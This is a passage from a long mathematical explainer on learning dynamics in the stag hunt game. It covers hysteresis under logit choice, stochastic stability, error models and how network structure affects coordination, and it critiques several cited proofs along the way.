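Leaving out duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang proves that in a symmetric two-player game, adding a single suitable action can make the branch lead to any equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching, even though the added action is always worse than one already available. Suppose hunters in the running game can also beat the bushes, which always pays exactly 1 less than hunting stag. Against a beater, stag pays 10 and hare pays nothing. At low β, a third of the population beats the bushes by mistake, which makes stag so attractive that the branch now leads to all-stag.

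Using the branch to select an outcome therefore makes sense only if its starting point fits the population. That starting point suits a new population with a fixed list of actions and no customs to draw on, but not a group that already hunts stag.

### Losing stag and failing to get it back

If a population starts at the stag equilibrium with β = 5 and β falls slowly, the share hunting stag at first declines only slightly, from 99.3 per cent to 97.6 at β = 4, 95.3 at β = 3.5 and 91.7 at β = 3.2. The equilibrium disappears just below β = 3.11, where the share drops from about 88 per cent to 0.2 and the average payoff falls from 3.43 to just under 2.

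Raising β again does not undo this. The population is now on the principal branch, and as β returns to 5 it follows that branch towards even fewer stag hunters. Since a stable hare equilibrium exists at every β, no further change in β can move the population off this branch, though in a finite group a run of unlikely choices still could. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, describe the same danger for two players with separate levels of rationality. Players close to such an edge can "fall off" after a small disturbance, and slowly restoring their original rationality does not return them to the good equilibrium. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that a society may do well to avoid these edges, even if this lowers total payoffs.

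The collapse can be so slow that an observer could easily mistake part of it for a stable level of cooperation. At β = 3, a population that starts with everyone hunting stag takes about 16 units of time to fall below two thirds, where one unit is the time in which each person revises once on average. For about 11 of those units, the share hunting stag is between 94 and 82 per cent, where the curve runs just under the diagonal.

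Because of this delay, stag hunting recovers from a drop in β if β returns to 4 before the share of stag hunters falls below 76.5 per cent, the boundary at β = 4. The share takes about 14 units of time to fall that far when β drops from 4 to 3, but only about one when β drops to 1.

Reducing all payoffs by the same proportion has the same effect as reducing β. With β fixed at 4, a flat tax of more than 22 per cent on all payoffs would eliminate the stag equilibrium, and repealing the tax later would not return the population to it.

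### When a spell of noise helps

Wolpert and colleagues also studied how a government could use hysteresis in the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and in a variant with the payoffs reversed in sign. The government could move the players from a poor equilibrium to one that was better for both by slowly imposing a separate tax on each player and then slowly removing it. In the variant, it could do so with both players gaining at every step.

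Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, work out when such a manoeuvre can succeed in a two-player coordination game. In one of their examples, the first player loses 10 by leaving one equilibrium and 5 by leaving the other, while the second player loses 2 and 4. The pair start near the equilibrium that the first player likes less, with noise levels of 1 for the first player and 2 for the second. Raising the first player's noise to 5 and then lowering it back to 1 increases that player's chance of choosing the first action from 5 to 99.7 per cent.

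The manoeuvre fails in the running game. Yang and colleagues prove that if both players lose more by leaving one equilibrium than by leaving the other, no sequence of changes to their noise levels can move them from the first to the second. Each hunter loses 2 by leaving all-hare and only 1 by leaving all-stag. A planner who can adjust only noise, even separately for each player, can therefore move the hunters from stag to hare but not from hare to stag.

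If a joint stag hunt pays 6, the direction reverses. All-stag is then risk-dominant, and the hare equilibrium exists only when β is above about 1.38. Suppose a population with β = 3 is stuck at the hare equilibrium, with 0.26 per cent hunting stag. If β falls to 1, the only equilibrium has 94 per cent hunting stag, so the share rises. After four or five units of time it passes 36.2 per cent, the boundary between the two outcomes at β = 3. If β returns to 3 any time after that, the population settles at 99.99 per cent stag, and average payoffs triple from about 2 to about 6.

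A temporary rise in noise therefore favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it is the better one. Before unsettling a group stuck on hare, it would be worth checking whether its threshold is above one half. If it is, the disruption would not help the group, and if a neighbouring group had settled on stag, the disruption would move it to hare.

### Learners who explore

The same pattern appears in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays and chooses between actions by the logit rule. Here the noise is deliberate, since an agent that never tries the action that looks worse cannot discover that it has become better. Leonardos and Piliouras study a smooth version. For two agents who start alike and share one β, it becomes, in the running game,

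dx/dt = x(1 − x) [ (3x − 2) − (1/β) ln(x/(1 − x)) ]

where x is each agent's probability of hunting stag. The first term in the square brackets pushes the agent towards the action that pays more, and the second pushes it towards an even split. The bracket is zero exactly when ln(x/(1 − x)) = β(3x − 2), so the equilibria and the boundary are those of the logit dynamic. Only the speed differs.

Leonardos and Piliouras simulated two such learners in a stag hunt where stag earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hare earns 2 against stag and 1.5 against hare. The threshold is therefore 0.6, and when both learners have the same β, the stag equilibrium exists only if β is above about 2.76. The learners started near all-stag with little exploration, increased it until the middle of the run, then reduced it to zero, and both ended up hunting hare.

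A single exploring agent is enough to cause this. In the running game, a partner who picks at random hunts stag half the time, so an agent with β = 4 responds by hunting stag only 11.9 per cent of the time. When the explorer starts to follow payoffs again, its partner nearly always hunts hare.

Each learner still does well by the common standard of regret, its total shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that an agent's regret stays bounded if the calculation gives the agent credit for exploring. But regret takes the other agent's behaviour as given, so it doesn't count the loss from both having left stag. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that exploration can lower or raise payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. In the version of the running game that pays each player 10 more whenever the other hunts stag, the same spell of exploration reduces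 each player's payoff from 14 to 2, and a larger bonus would increase the loss.

### Does growing accuracy run into a barrier?

McKelvey and Palfrey assume that β can keep rising as people gain experience. Compte (2025) questions this in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*. People can improve their estimates of each action's payoff only if those payoffs are stable, and in some games more accurate responses make behaviour less stable.

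In Compte's model, everyone responds at once, by the logit rule, to what the others did in the previous round. Accuracy, β, starts at 0 and rises in small steps for as long as repeated responses settle at a stable equilibrium. The highest accuracy reachable this way is the barrier to learning. One of his examples has three actions that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a fourth that is an equilibrium when both players choose it. For one set of payoffs, the barrier is at β = 2.62, where players choose the fourth action only 34 per cent of the time. The process becomes stable again above β = 7.24, but players whose accuracy grows gradually never reach that level.

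The running game has no such barrier. Responses settle if the slope of the S-shaped curve at the equilibrium is less than 1. Along the principal branch, the slope 3βx(1 − x) starts at zero, peaks at 0.495 when β is about 0.86, and then falls back towards zero. A small disturbance therefore shrinks by at least half in every round, and accuracy can grow without limit. Compte suggests that in games with several equilibria, his process can pick out the one most easily learned. In this stag hunt, that equilibrium is all-hare.

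Behaviour can cycle in Compte's example because an action that becomes more common makes some other action attractive. In a stag hunt, each action becomes more attractive as more people choose it, so the share of stag hunters moves steadily in one direction until it reaches an equilibrium. If that is the worse equilibrium, nothing in the learning process moves the population away from it.

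## Which outcome does a finite population favour in the long run?

In the running game, a finite population that revises by log-linear learning spends more time with a hare majority than with a stag majority at every positive β. As β grows, the share of time in which everyone hunts hare approaches 100 per cent. These long-run shares do not depend on the starting point. A population that begins with everyone hunting stag may keep doing so for a very long time, but a run of unlikely choices eventually takes it across the threshold. Crossing back requires a much less likely run.

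In log-linear learning, one randomly drawn person at a time revises by the logit rule. These long-run shares then follow a simple formula that depends on a function called the potential.

### The potential of the running game

A potential gives every combination of actions a number, which changes by exactly the payoff gain or loss of whoever switches. For two hunters it is:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
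|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 0 | 2 |

If your partner hunts stag, switching from hare to stag raises your payoff from 3 to 4 and the potential from 0 to 1. If your partner hunts hare, switching from stag to hare raises both your payoff and the potential from 0 to 2. Any stag hunt has a potential equal to a − c when both players hunt stag, d − b when both hunt hare, and 0 when their choices differ. The potential of each equilibrium is then the payoff a player loses by leaving it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of games with a potential in 1996.

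A high potential does not mean a high total payoff. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls the equilibrium with the highest potential "efficient" because it considers systems designed to align the potential with social welfare. By that definition, the efficient outcome of the running game would be all-hare, which pays everyone half as much as all-stag. Paying each person 10 more whenever the other hunts stag would widen the payoff gap without changing the potential.

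### Why the long-run shares follow the potential

In the paper that introduced log-linear learning, Blume showed that the long-run share of time in each state is proportional to

exp(β × potential)

where a state is a full list of who is doing what. The proof compares two states that differ in only one person's action. Let u(S) and u(H) be this person's payoffs from stag and hare, given what the others are doing. In a group of N, the chance that this person revises next and picks stag is

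(1/N) × exp(βu(S)) / (exp(βu(S)) + exp(βu(H)))

The chance of the reverse move is the same expression with exp(βu(H)) in the numerator. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent if the population spends exp(β(u(S) − u(H))) times as long in the state where this person hunts stag as in the state where they hunt hare. Since u(S) − u(H) is the difference in potential between the two states, this condition holds for every such pair if the share of time the population spends in each state is proportional to exp(β × potential).

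This property is called detailed balance. If moves between each pair of states cancel out on average, the distribution stays the same over time. It is the only distribution that does, because the logit rule gives every action some chance, so the population can get from any state to any other.

### Two hunters

For a pair, the weights are exp(β) for stag-stag, exp(2β) for hare-hare and 1 for each of the two mismatches. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares of time:

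| β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.35 | 26% | 37% | 37% | 2.34 |
| 1 | 22% | 61% | 17% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 2.09 |

The row for β = 1 shows detailed balance. The pair is at hare-hare 61 per cent of the time. A given hunter revises in half of all steps and picks stag with probability 11.9 per cent, so this hunter switches from hare-hare to stag in 3.6 per cent of all steps. The same hunter is the only one hunting stag 8.3 per cent of the time. He revises in half of those steps and picks hare with probability 88.1 per cent, so he returns the pair to hare-hare in 3.6 per cent of all steps too.

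The share of time at stag-stag is 1/(1 + exp(β) + 2exp(−β)). It peaks at only 26 per cent, when exp(2β) = 2, or β = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35. Increasing rationality up to that point reduces mismatches, so the population spends more time at both equilibria. Beyond it, further increases mostly add to the time at hare-hare. The average payoff peaks at 2.38 when β is about 0.77 and then falls towards 2.

The pair would do much better if they pooled their catch and split it evenly. Each would then get 4 from a joint stag hunt, 2 from a joint hare hunt and 1.5 from a mismatch. As Maddux and colleagues note, when everyone receives the same payoff, that payoff is a potential. Stag-stag now has both the highest potential and the highest payoff, and the pair would spend 77 per cent of the time there at β = 1 and 99.6 per cent at β = 3. Sharing works because a lone stag hunter now gets 1.5 instead of nothing,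 which lowers the threshold from two thirds to one sixth.

### Larger groups

Now let N people each earn their average payoff against all the others. If k people hunt stag, a hare hunter who joins them gains 3k/(N − 1) − 2, which is negative while k is small. Adding up these gains from an all-hare start gives the potential of a state with k stag hunters:

Φ(k) = 3k(k − 1) / (2(N − 1)) − 2k

This version sets the potential of all-hare at 0. Only differences in potential matter, so for N = 2 it agrees with the table above once 2 is added to every entry.

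Many states have the same number of stag hunters. A group of eleven can have one stag hunter in 11 ways and five in 462 ways. The long-run share of time with k stag hunters is therefore proportional to

C(N, k) × exp(βΦ(k))

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of N. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, derives the equivalent formula for a wide class of noisy choice rules.

To see that hare always has the advantage, compare a state in which k people hunt stag with its mirror image, in which k people hunt hare. The number of ways is the same for both. If k is less than half of N, the difference in potential simplifies to

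Φ(N − k) − Φ(k) = −(N − 2k)/2

so a stag majority is less common than the equally large hare majority by a factor of exp(−β(N − 2k)/2). With eleven hunters and β = 1, a split of seven to four in favour of stag is 22 per cent as common as a split of seven to four in favour of hare. The factor is below 1 for every positive β and every group size.

At β = 1, an average of 2.4 of the eleven hunters (22 per cent) hunt stag, slightly above the large-population equilibrium of 19.6 per cent. A majority hunt stag at once about 8 per cent of the time. At β = 5, all eleven hunt hare 99.95 per cent of the time and all eleven hunt stag about one trillionth of the time. All-stag is still about 220 times as common as eight stag hunters and three hare hunters, and the distribution has a second, tiny peak there.

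Those peaks are at the stable logit equilibria from the previous section, and the unstable equilibrium is in the dip between them. This is because, in a large group, neighbouring counts are equally common where x/(1 − x) = exp(β(3x − 2)), which is the equation for a logit equilibrium. A very large population at β = 5 can thus stay near either stable equilibrium for a very long time, even though its long-run distribution is almost entirely at the hare equilibrium.

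### The cost of escape

A group of N people can leave all-hare only if enough of them hunt stag at a loss. The first loses 2, and the loss shrinks to zero by the time two thirds of the group hunt stag. It averages 1 across those 2N/3 people, so the total is about 2N/3. Leaving all-stag requires people to hunt hare at a loss that starts at 1 and reaches zero after N/3 of them have switched, for a total of about N/6.

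Each total is an escape barrier, equal to the drop in potential between an equilibrium and the lowest point on the way out. When β is high, the chance of an escape is roughly exp(−β × barrier), and the barrier is roughly four times as large for all-hare as for all-stag. In the group of eleven, the exact barriers are 7.7 for all-hare and 2.2 for all-stag.

The factor of four is the square of two, the ratio between the losses from leaving the two equilibria. Doubling the loss from leaving hare makes each error less likely and increases the number of errors needed to escape. The equilibrium that is easier to escape is therefore always the risk-dominated one.

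At moderate β, escape is easier than the simple formula suggests, because mixed groups can arise in many more ways than uniform ones. For a large group at β = 5, the formula predicts that the logarithm of the chance of leaving all-hare is about −3.33 per person, but the actual value is about −2.72. For leaving the stag equilibrium, the formula predicts −0.83 and the actual value is −0.23. The barrier to leaving the stag equilibrium shrinks to zero as β falls to 3.11, where that equilibrium disappears. How long an escape takes also depends on who interacts with whom.

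### Counting errors instead of adding up losses

An equilibrium is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the long-run distribution as noise goes to zero. The best-known results on stochastic stability use the uniform-mistake rule instead of logit choice. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), everyone plays against everyone else and chooses the best reply to the previous round, apart from a small, constant chance of error. In Peyton Young's model from the same year, players see only a random sample of recent play. In both models, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one in two-action coordination games.

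Under this rule, only the number of errors needed to leave each outcome matters, which is about 2N/3 for all-hare and N/3 for all-stag. Eleven hunters need seven errors to leave all-hare and four to leave all-stag. If they revise one at a time with an error rate of 1 per cent, each extra error makes all-stag 99 times rarer relative to all-hare, so the three extra errors make it about a million times rarer.

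The uniform rule and the logit rule agree because an escape from all-hare requires all the errors that an escape from all-stag does, and more. To leave all-stag, N/3 people must make errors that lose between 0 and 1. To leave all-hare, N/3 people must make errors of the same sizes, and another N/3 must make errors that lose between 1 and 2. Escape from all-hare is therefore less likely under any rule in which the chance of an error depends only on the loss and doesn't rise with it.

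Blume turned this reasoning into a theorem about rules in which the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal β times a function g of the payoff difference Δ, where g never falls as Δ grows. For logit choice, g is Δ itself, and for uniform mistakes it depends only on the sign of Δ. If g treats the two actions alike, so that g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), a large enough population selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as noise vanishes. If g does not, there is some coordination game in which the population selects the other equilibrium.

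The two rules can disagree when the payoff advantage of stag is not linear in x, the share of the population hunting stag. Suppose hunting stag takes three people. Stag pays 3.5 if two randomly chosen partners also hunt stag and nothing otherwise, while hare always pays 1. The advantage of stag is then 3.5x² − 1, which is zero at x = 0.53. Leaving all-hare takes errors by 53 per cent of the group, while leaving all-stag takes errors by only 47 per cent, so uniform mistakes select all-hare. Logit choice selects all-stag because it takes into account the payoff lost through these errors, which totals 0.36N when leaving all-hare and 0.52N when leaving all-stag. Leaving all-stag takes fewer errors, but each loses more on average. This is an instance of Blume's example showing that the two rules can disagree.

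### Can suitable errors select any equilibrium?

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that results of this kind depend on an unexplained assumption about errors. If errors are experiments, people should experiment less when they are doing well. In their example, players earn 8 each if they all coordinate on the first action and 6 each if they all coordinate on the second, but the second is risk-dominant. They saw no reason why people already earning the highest possible payoff would experiment as often as people who know that something better exists.

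In the running game, suppose the error rate is ε where hare is the best reply and ε^α where stag is the best reply. The probability of escaping from hare is then about ε^(2N/3), and the probability of escaping from stag is about ε^(αN/3). If α is above 2, stag is harder to leave, and as ε goes to zero the population spends all its time there.

Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. Any long-run distribution that is possible without errors, such as all-stag, all-hare or an even split of time between them, is the limit under some set of error rates that shrink to zero at different speeds. Adding small errors therefore doesn't narrow down the possible outcomes without a theory of how error rates vary from state to state. Bergin and Lipman offered this as a reason to develop such theories.

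The different speeds are essential, because all-hare still wins in the limit if people in the stag basin are a hundred times more careful and that ratio stays fixed as errors become rarer. But the limit gives the right answer only for hunters who hardly ever err, and real groups do not have vanishing noise. If the eleven hunters err 1 per cent of the time when hare is the best reply and 0.01 per cent of the time when stag is, all-stag is about 107 times as common as all-hare. If both error rates then fall tenfold, all-hare becomes about ten times as common as all-stag.

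Logit choice also has error rates that shrink at different speeds. Someone in an all-hare group errs with probability close to exp(−2β), and someone in an all-stag group with probability close to exp(−β). This works against stag, because errors that lose more payoff become rare faster. Blume's condition rules out the reversal in Bergin and Lipman's example, where errors that lose the same payoff are rarer under one equilibrium than under the other.

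A further reply derives the error rates from a choice about how careful to be. In the model of van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, players can make slips less likely by taking more care, which is unpleasant, and avoiding slips altogether is prohibitively so. With one of their cost functions, the best slip probability is

δ / (δ + loss)

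where δ measures how unpleasant care is. Suppose a slip means picking an action by coin toss. It loses 1 on average in an all-hare group and 0.5 in an all-stag group. At δ = 0.01 hare hunters slip 1 per cent of the time and stag hunters 2 per cent. As van Damme and Weibull put it, the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium is "deeper" as well as larger, so it still wins.

This answers the objection only if people decide how careful to be by what an error would lose them. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result arises because players focus on payoff losses when they choose their error rates, not because control is costly. Bergin and Lipman's experimenters respond instead to how much they are earning, which can lead the population to a different outcome.

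For instance, let the chance of an error be exp(−β × the payoff of the better action), so that people err less when they can earn more. In the running game, the escape costs are then about 1.56N from hare and 1.11N from stag, so the population still favours hare in the long run. But in the version that pays each person 10 more whenever the other hunts stag, the escape costs are 3.78N and 3.89N, so it favours stag. The bonus makes no difference to logit learners. We can't use the mathematics of stochastic stability to settle whether people become more careful when an error would lose them more or when their payoffs are high, because that is a question about behaviour.

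Differences in taste can also break the symmetry between the actions. In *Evolution & Learning in Games*, Carvalho describes a 2004 model by David Myatt and Christopher Wallace in which newcomers replace existing players one at a time. Each newcomer has slightly different payoffs and chooses the best reply given those payoffs. If tastes for the two coordinated outcomes vary equally, the population selects the risk-dominant one. But with two hunters and the losses of the running game, it selects stag if tastes for a joint hare hunt vary more than twice as much as tastes for a joint stag hunt. Newcomers who dislike hare enough to hunt stag when the other player hunts hare are then more common than newcomers who dislike stag enough to hunt hare when the other player hunts stag, even though the typical loss from the first choice is twice as large.

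### When the revision rule matters

*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig and Pavel, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the standard result, following a 2012 analysis by Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma: the game has a potential, players revise one at a time, and a revising player can choose any action. The last is easy to meet with only two actions, but the other two matter even in small games.

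When two hunters always revise at the same moment, each responds to what the other did last time. At β = 1, they both hunt stag 9 per cent of the time and both hunt hare 48 per cent of the time. They mismatch the remaining 43 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when they take turns revising. A mismatched pair tends to swap roles, because each hunter tends to copy the other's last action. All-hare is still the favoured outcome as β grows. In a large group where everyone revises at once, both escape costs double, to 4N/3 and N/3, so their ratio stays the same.

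In other games, simultaneous revision can prevent coordination. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both to their own right. Suppose passing is worth 1 and blocking each other is worth 0. If they take turns to revise, they block each other less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 5. If they always revise together, they block each other half the time at every β. Marden and Shamma showed that the standard result still holds with some simultaneous revision under extra conditions. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) gives a general method for finding the stochastically stable states under any pattern of simultaneous revision.

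How often people revise their choice can also matter, if it depends on their current action. Blume points out that letting users of one action reconsider more often than users of the other does not affect which equilibrium is selected as β goes to infinity, but it can at a fixed β. In the running game with β = 5, all-stag becomes more common than all-hare if hare hunters reconsider more than about twelve times as often as stag hunters. At β = 1, a ratio of 1.65 is enough. Contented stag hunters who seldom reconsider could therefore keep a group at stag much of the time, even if they are no more accurate when they do reconsider.

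A game in which players have different payoffs shows why an exact potential is needed. Ann and Bob from the previous section now value meeting at the harbour at 5 and 1 respectively, and meeting at the station at 2 each, payoffs that Van Damme and Weibull use in one of their examples. The harbour is risk-dominant, since 5 × 1 is more than 2 × 2. But Bob loses only 1 by going to the station alone, after which Ann gains by following him, while whoever leaves the station first loses 2. Under log-linear learning with a common high β, they therefore spend nearly all their time at the station.

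This game has a potential only in a looser sense, in which each player's gains are proportional to changes in the potential, but by a different factor for Ann than for Bob. That potential is highest at the harbour, yet the learning process does not favour the harbour in the long run. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer show that log-linear learning can fail to favour the potential's maximum when a game lacks an exact potential, and they later described the standard result as a "knife-edge" one. If Bob's payoffs were 7/3 times as large, the game would have an exact potential and the pair would favour the harbour. Multiplying his β by 7/3 would also make the pair favour the harbour, so when payoffs are unequal, the outcome favoured in the long run can depend on which player is more rational.

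## How do connections between people affect the outcome and the time it takes?

So far, everyone in the population has met everyone else. Suppose instead that each hunter plays the same game only with a fixed set of neighbours. All-hare is still the most likely outcome in the long run, whatever the pattern of links. But the links affect what share of the time the whole group spends there, and the time it takes to get there can range from a dozen revisions per person to more than a hundred billion, depending on the pattern.

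### Stag hunts on a network

Wang and colleagues study log-linear learning on a network in which each person chooses one action and plays it against every neighbour. Hunting stag yields 1 − θ for each neighbour who also hunts stag and −θ for each neighbour who does not, while hunting hare yields 0. Stag is the better choice when the share of neighbours hunting stag is above the threshold θ, which they call the difficulty of the task.

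In the running game, the payoff advantage of stag is 3x − 2 = 3(x − 2/3). Only payoff differences matter under logit choice, so this is their game with θ = 2/3 and β multiplied by 3. Values of β below are for the running game unless they come with a value of θ.

The potential of the whole network is the sum of the two-hunter potentials from the previous section, one for each link. A link between two hare hunters adds 2, a link between two stag hunters adds 1, and a mismatched link adds 0. All-hare therefore has the highest potential on any network. All-stag's potential is lower by 1 per link, so each link makes it rarer relative to all-hare by a factor of exp(β). A ring of eleven hunters has eleven links, so at β = 1 all-stag is about 1/60,000 as common as all-hare.

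### More links, less rationality

Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run chance that everyone plays the risk-dominant action rises with β and with every link added to the network. The effect of β follows from the formula for the stationary distribution, since a higher β moves weight towards the state with the highest potential. In the running game, a new link multiplies the weight of each state by exp(2β) if it joins two hare hunters, exp(β) if it joins two stag hunters and 1 if it joins one of each. All-hare always gets the largest factor and some other states get a smaller one, so all-hare's share of the total weight rises.

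They prove a similar result for regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, K. A higher K makes the risk-dominant outcome more likely. Their proof assumes that when the number of people is even, one can always raise K by one by dividing everyone into unlinked pairs and linking each pair. This is impossible for two teams of three in which everyone is linked to all three members of the other team, because the only missing links are inside the teams and three people can't be divided into pairs. In the running game, six people with four neighbours each still hunt hare together more often than these two teams do, so the conclusion holds in this case. The result about adding single links doesn't need the assumption.

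How rational do people have to be for the whole group to play the risk-dominant action at least a share 1 − δ of the time? Wang and colleagues give an upper bound. In a regular network, a state in which m people play the other action has a potential at least mK|θ − 1/2| below the maximum. The total weight of all states is therefore no more than it would be if N people chose independently and each lost K|θ − 1/2| by deviating. This gives

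β needed ≤ ln(p / (1 − p)) / (K|θ − 1/2|), where p = (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For 14 people, θ = 0.3 and 90 per cent reliability, the bound is about 4.1 with six neighbours each and 2.0 with twelve.

The rationality actually needed is much lower than the bound, at about 1.2 with six neighbours and 0.59 with twelve. The bound is loose because it understates the loss from the most common deviation, in which one person leaves all-stag alone. With θ = 0.3, that person loses 0.7 per neighbour, but the bound includes only 0.2. Wang and colleagues state that the rationality needed is proportional to 1/K, which an upper bound cannot establish. But counting only the states with a single deviator gives a lower bound of 6.9/K in this example, so the requirement does fall roughly as 1/K.

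In the paper, the "probability of coordination" is the share of time the group spends at the risk-dominant outcome. In the paper's example with θ = 0.3, that outcome is all-stag, which is also the better one. In the running game it is all-hare, so more links and more rationality would make the group hunt hare more reliably and make all-stag even rarer.

### Is it the neighbours or the stakes?

Payoffs in this model add up over neighbours, so a hunter with ten neighbours has five times as much at stake as a hunter with two. Like doubling all payoffs, having more neighbours therefore has the same effect as raising β. Giving each hunter the average payoff over neighbours instead of the sum separates this effect from that of the network's structure. In a regular network, where every hunter has K neighbours, averaging is the same as dividing β by K.

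The table gives the β at which eleven hunters are all hunting hare 90 per cent of the time.

| | Ring, 2 neighbours each | Everyone linked, 10 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs summed | 1.24 | 0.23 |
| Payoffs averaged | 2.49 | 2.35 |

Going from two neighbours to ten cuts the requirement by about 80 per cent when payoffs are summed, but by about 6 per cent when they are averaged. Almost all of the benefit of having more neighbours therefore comes from higher stakes.

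With averaged payoffs, a fully linked group spends more time at all-hare than any other regular network of the same size, at every β. Across all the ways to choose m stag hunters, the average number of stag–stag links divided by K is the same in every regular network. Every choice gives exactly this average value in a fully linked group, but in any other regular network some choices give more and others less. Because the exponential function curves upwards, this variation adds to the total weight of the states with m stag hunters, which leaves a smaller share of time for all-hare. The fully linked group's small advantage fades as β grows, because the first person to leave all-hare loses 2 however many neighbours he has. At β = 5, eleven hunters are all hunting hare about 99.95 per cent of the time in either network.

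A hunter who joins a separate hunt with each neighbour should add up the payoffs, while one who picks a neighbour at random each day should average them.

In an earlier version of the model, adding neighbours also raised the threshold. In *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games*, Zhang and Vasconcelos (2023) averaged the benefit over a player's K neighbours but charged a cost of θ/N for each one, which makes the threshold Kθ/N. They proved that more neighbours make the favoured outcome more likely once K is above N/(2θ), and their numerical results suggest that more neighbours make it less likely below this level. The effect changes direction because the threshold depends on K. For 20 people and θ = 3, the threshold is 0.3 with two neighbours, 0.45 with three and 0.6 with four. Going from two neighbours to three brings the game closer to an even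 contest between the two equilibria, and going beyond four takes it further away again. With seven or more neighbours the threshold is above 1, so joining the task brings a net loss even when all neighbours join, and the outcome that becomes so reliable is everyone refusing.

### Sharing out a fixed number of links

If links are costly, it matters who gets them. Wang and colleagues prove that for a given number of links and a small enough β, the risk-dominant outcome is most likely when everyone has the same number of neighbours, or as near to it as possible. The potential of all-hare depends only on the number of links, so the best network is the one with the smallest total weight over all states. At low β, that total depends on how much the potential varies across states. In the running game, the variance is

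(9/16) × number of links + (1/16) × Σ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the number of neighbours person i has. For a fixed number of links, the sum of squares is smallest when the dᵢ are equal.

Four hunters joined by three links can form a line or a star. In the line, the two hunters at the ends have one neighbour each and the two in the middle have two each. In the star, the hunter at the centre has three neighbours and the others have one each. The total weight for the star exceeds that for the line by exactly (exp(2β) − exp(β))², so all four hunt hare more often in the line at every positive β. At β = 1, they do so 65.1 per cent of the time in the line and 62.9 per cent in the star.

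Extending this to every network and every β is harder. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality*, claimed that any regular network beats any irregular one with the same numbers of people and links. They showed that the potential has the same average over all states in both networks but a smaller variance in the regular one, and concluded that the sum of its exponentials must also be smaller. An equal average and a smaller variance do not guarantee a smaller sum. The numbers 3, −1, −1, −1 have the same average as 2, 2, −2, −2 and a smaller variance, but their exponentials add up to 21.2, compared with 15.0 for the second set.

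The claim itself is also false. Suppose 20 people form two groups of ten, and everyone is linked to everyone else in their group, except that one pair in each group is not linked. Two links between the groups connect these four people, so everyone has nine neighbours and the network is regular. If one group hunts stag while the other hunts hare, only those two links join people who play different actions. With θ = 0.51 and β = 2, all 20 play the risk-dominant action 93.1 per cent of the time. If the 20 people instead sit in a circle, each linked to the four nearest people on either side and the person opposite, moving one end of a single link makes the network irregular, since one person then has eight neighbours and another has ten. Yet all 20 play the risk-dominant action more often in this irregular network, 97.1 per cent of the time. Splits between groups matter most when the threshold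 is close to one half, because the two actions are then almost equally good for a group with few outside links.

Wang and colleagues now describe it as an open question whether regular networks are best at every β. They prove a lower bound on the chance of coordination that holds at any β and is highest for regular networks, but a higher lower bound does not guarantee a higher chance. In their simulations with 14 people and 42 links, the regular network did better than the random irregular ones they tried.

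They also present a theorem that evenly spread links are best at every β once the network is large enough. If every person picks an action by coin toss, the potential is a sum of many small contributions, and under mild conditions a central limit theorem implies that its rescaled distribution approaches a bell curve. They then replace the average of exp(β × potential) with its value for an exact bell curve, which depends only on the variance.

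The central limit theorem does not justify this last step. It describes typical states, in which about half the people hunt stag, whereas the average of the exponential depends heavily on rare states in which nearly everyone does the same thing. For a ring of 20 hunters at β = 1, the exact share of time at all-hare is 58 per cent, but the bell-curve approximation gives exp(0.15 × 20), or about 20, which is impossible for a probability. The error grows with the length of the ring. The theorem for large networks therefore remains unproved, though its conclusion may still be right for many networks. Wang and colleagues found in simulations that the disadvantage of irregular networks grew roughly in line with the variance in the number of neighbours, as the approximation predicts.

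Two related papers let links vary in strength. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, give each link a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies its payoffs, and penalize the total weight. If any two people can be linked, one of the best designs gives every link the same weight, and once people are rational enough, the best weight falls as β rises. This is the stakes effect again, because a link's weight matters only through its product with β. When only some links are possible, equal weights may no longer be best. In a line of five people, the two end links should be slightly stronger than the middle ones (0.536 against 0.506 in one example), presumably because the people at the ends have only one neighbour to coordinate with. Wang and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Optimizing Coordination among Bounded Rational Agents*,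 study weighted regular networks with few links, including patterns from a classic 1951 experiment on communication in small groups.

### How long does it take?

Long-run shares are of little use if the population never reaches them. Suppose everyone starts by hunting stag in the running game, with β = 5 and payoffs averaged over neighbours. As before, each person revises once per unit of time on average.

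| Group | Time until half or more hunt hare |
|---|---|
| 11 people, everyone linked | about 280 |
| 100 people, everyone linked | about 140 billion |
| 11 people in a ring | about 25 |
| A very long ring | about 14 |

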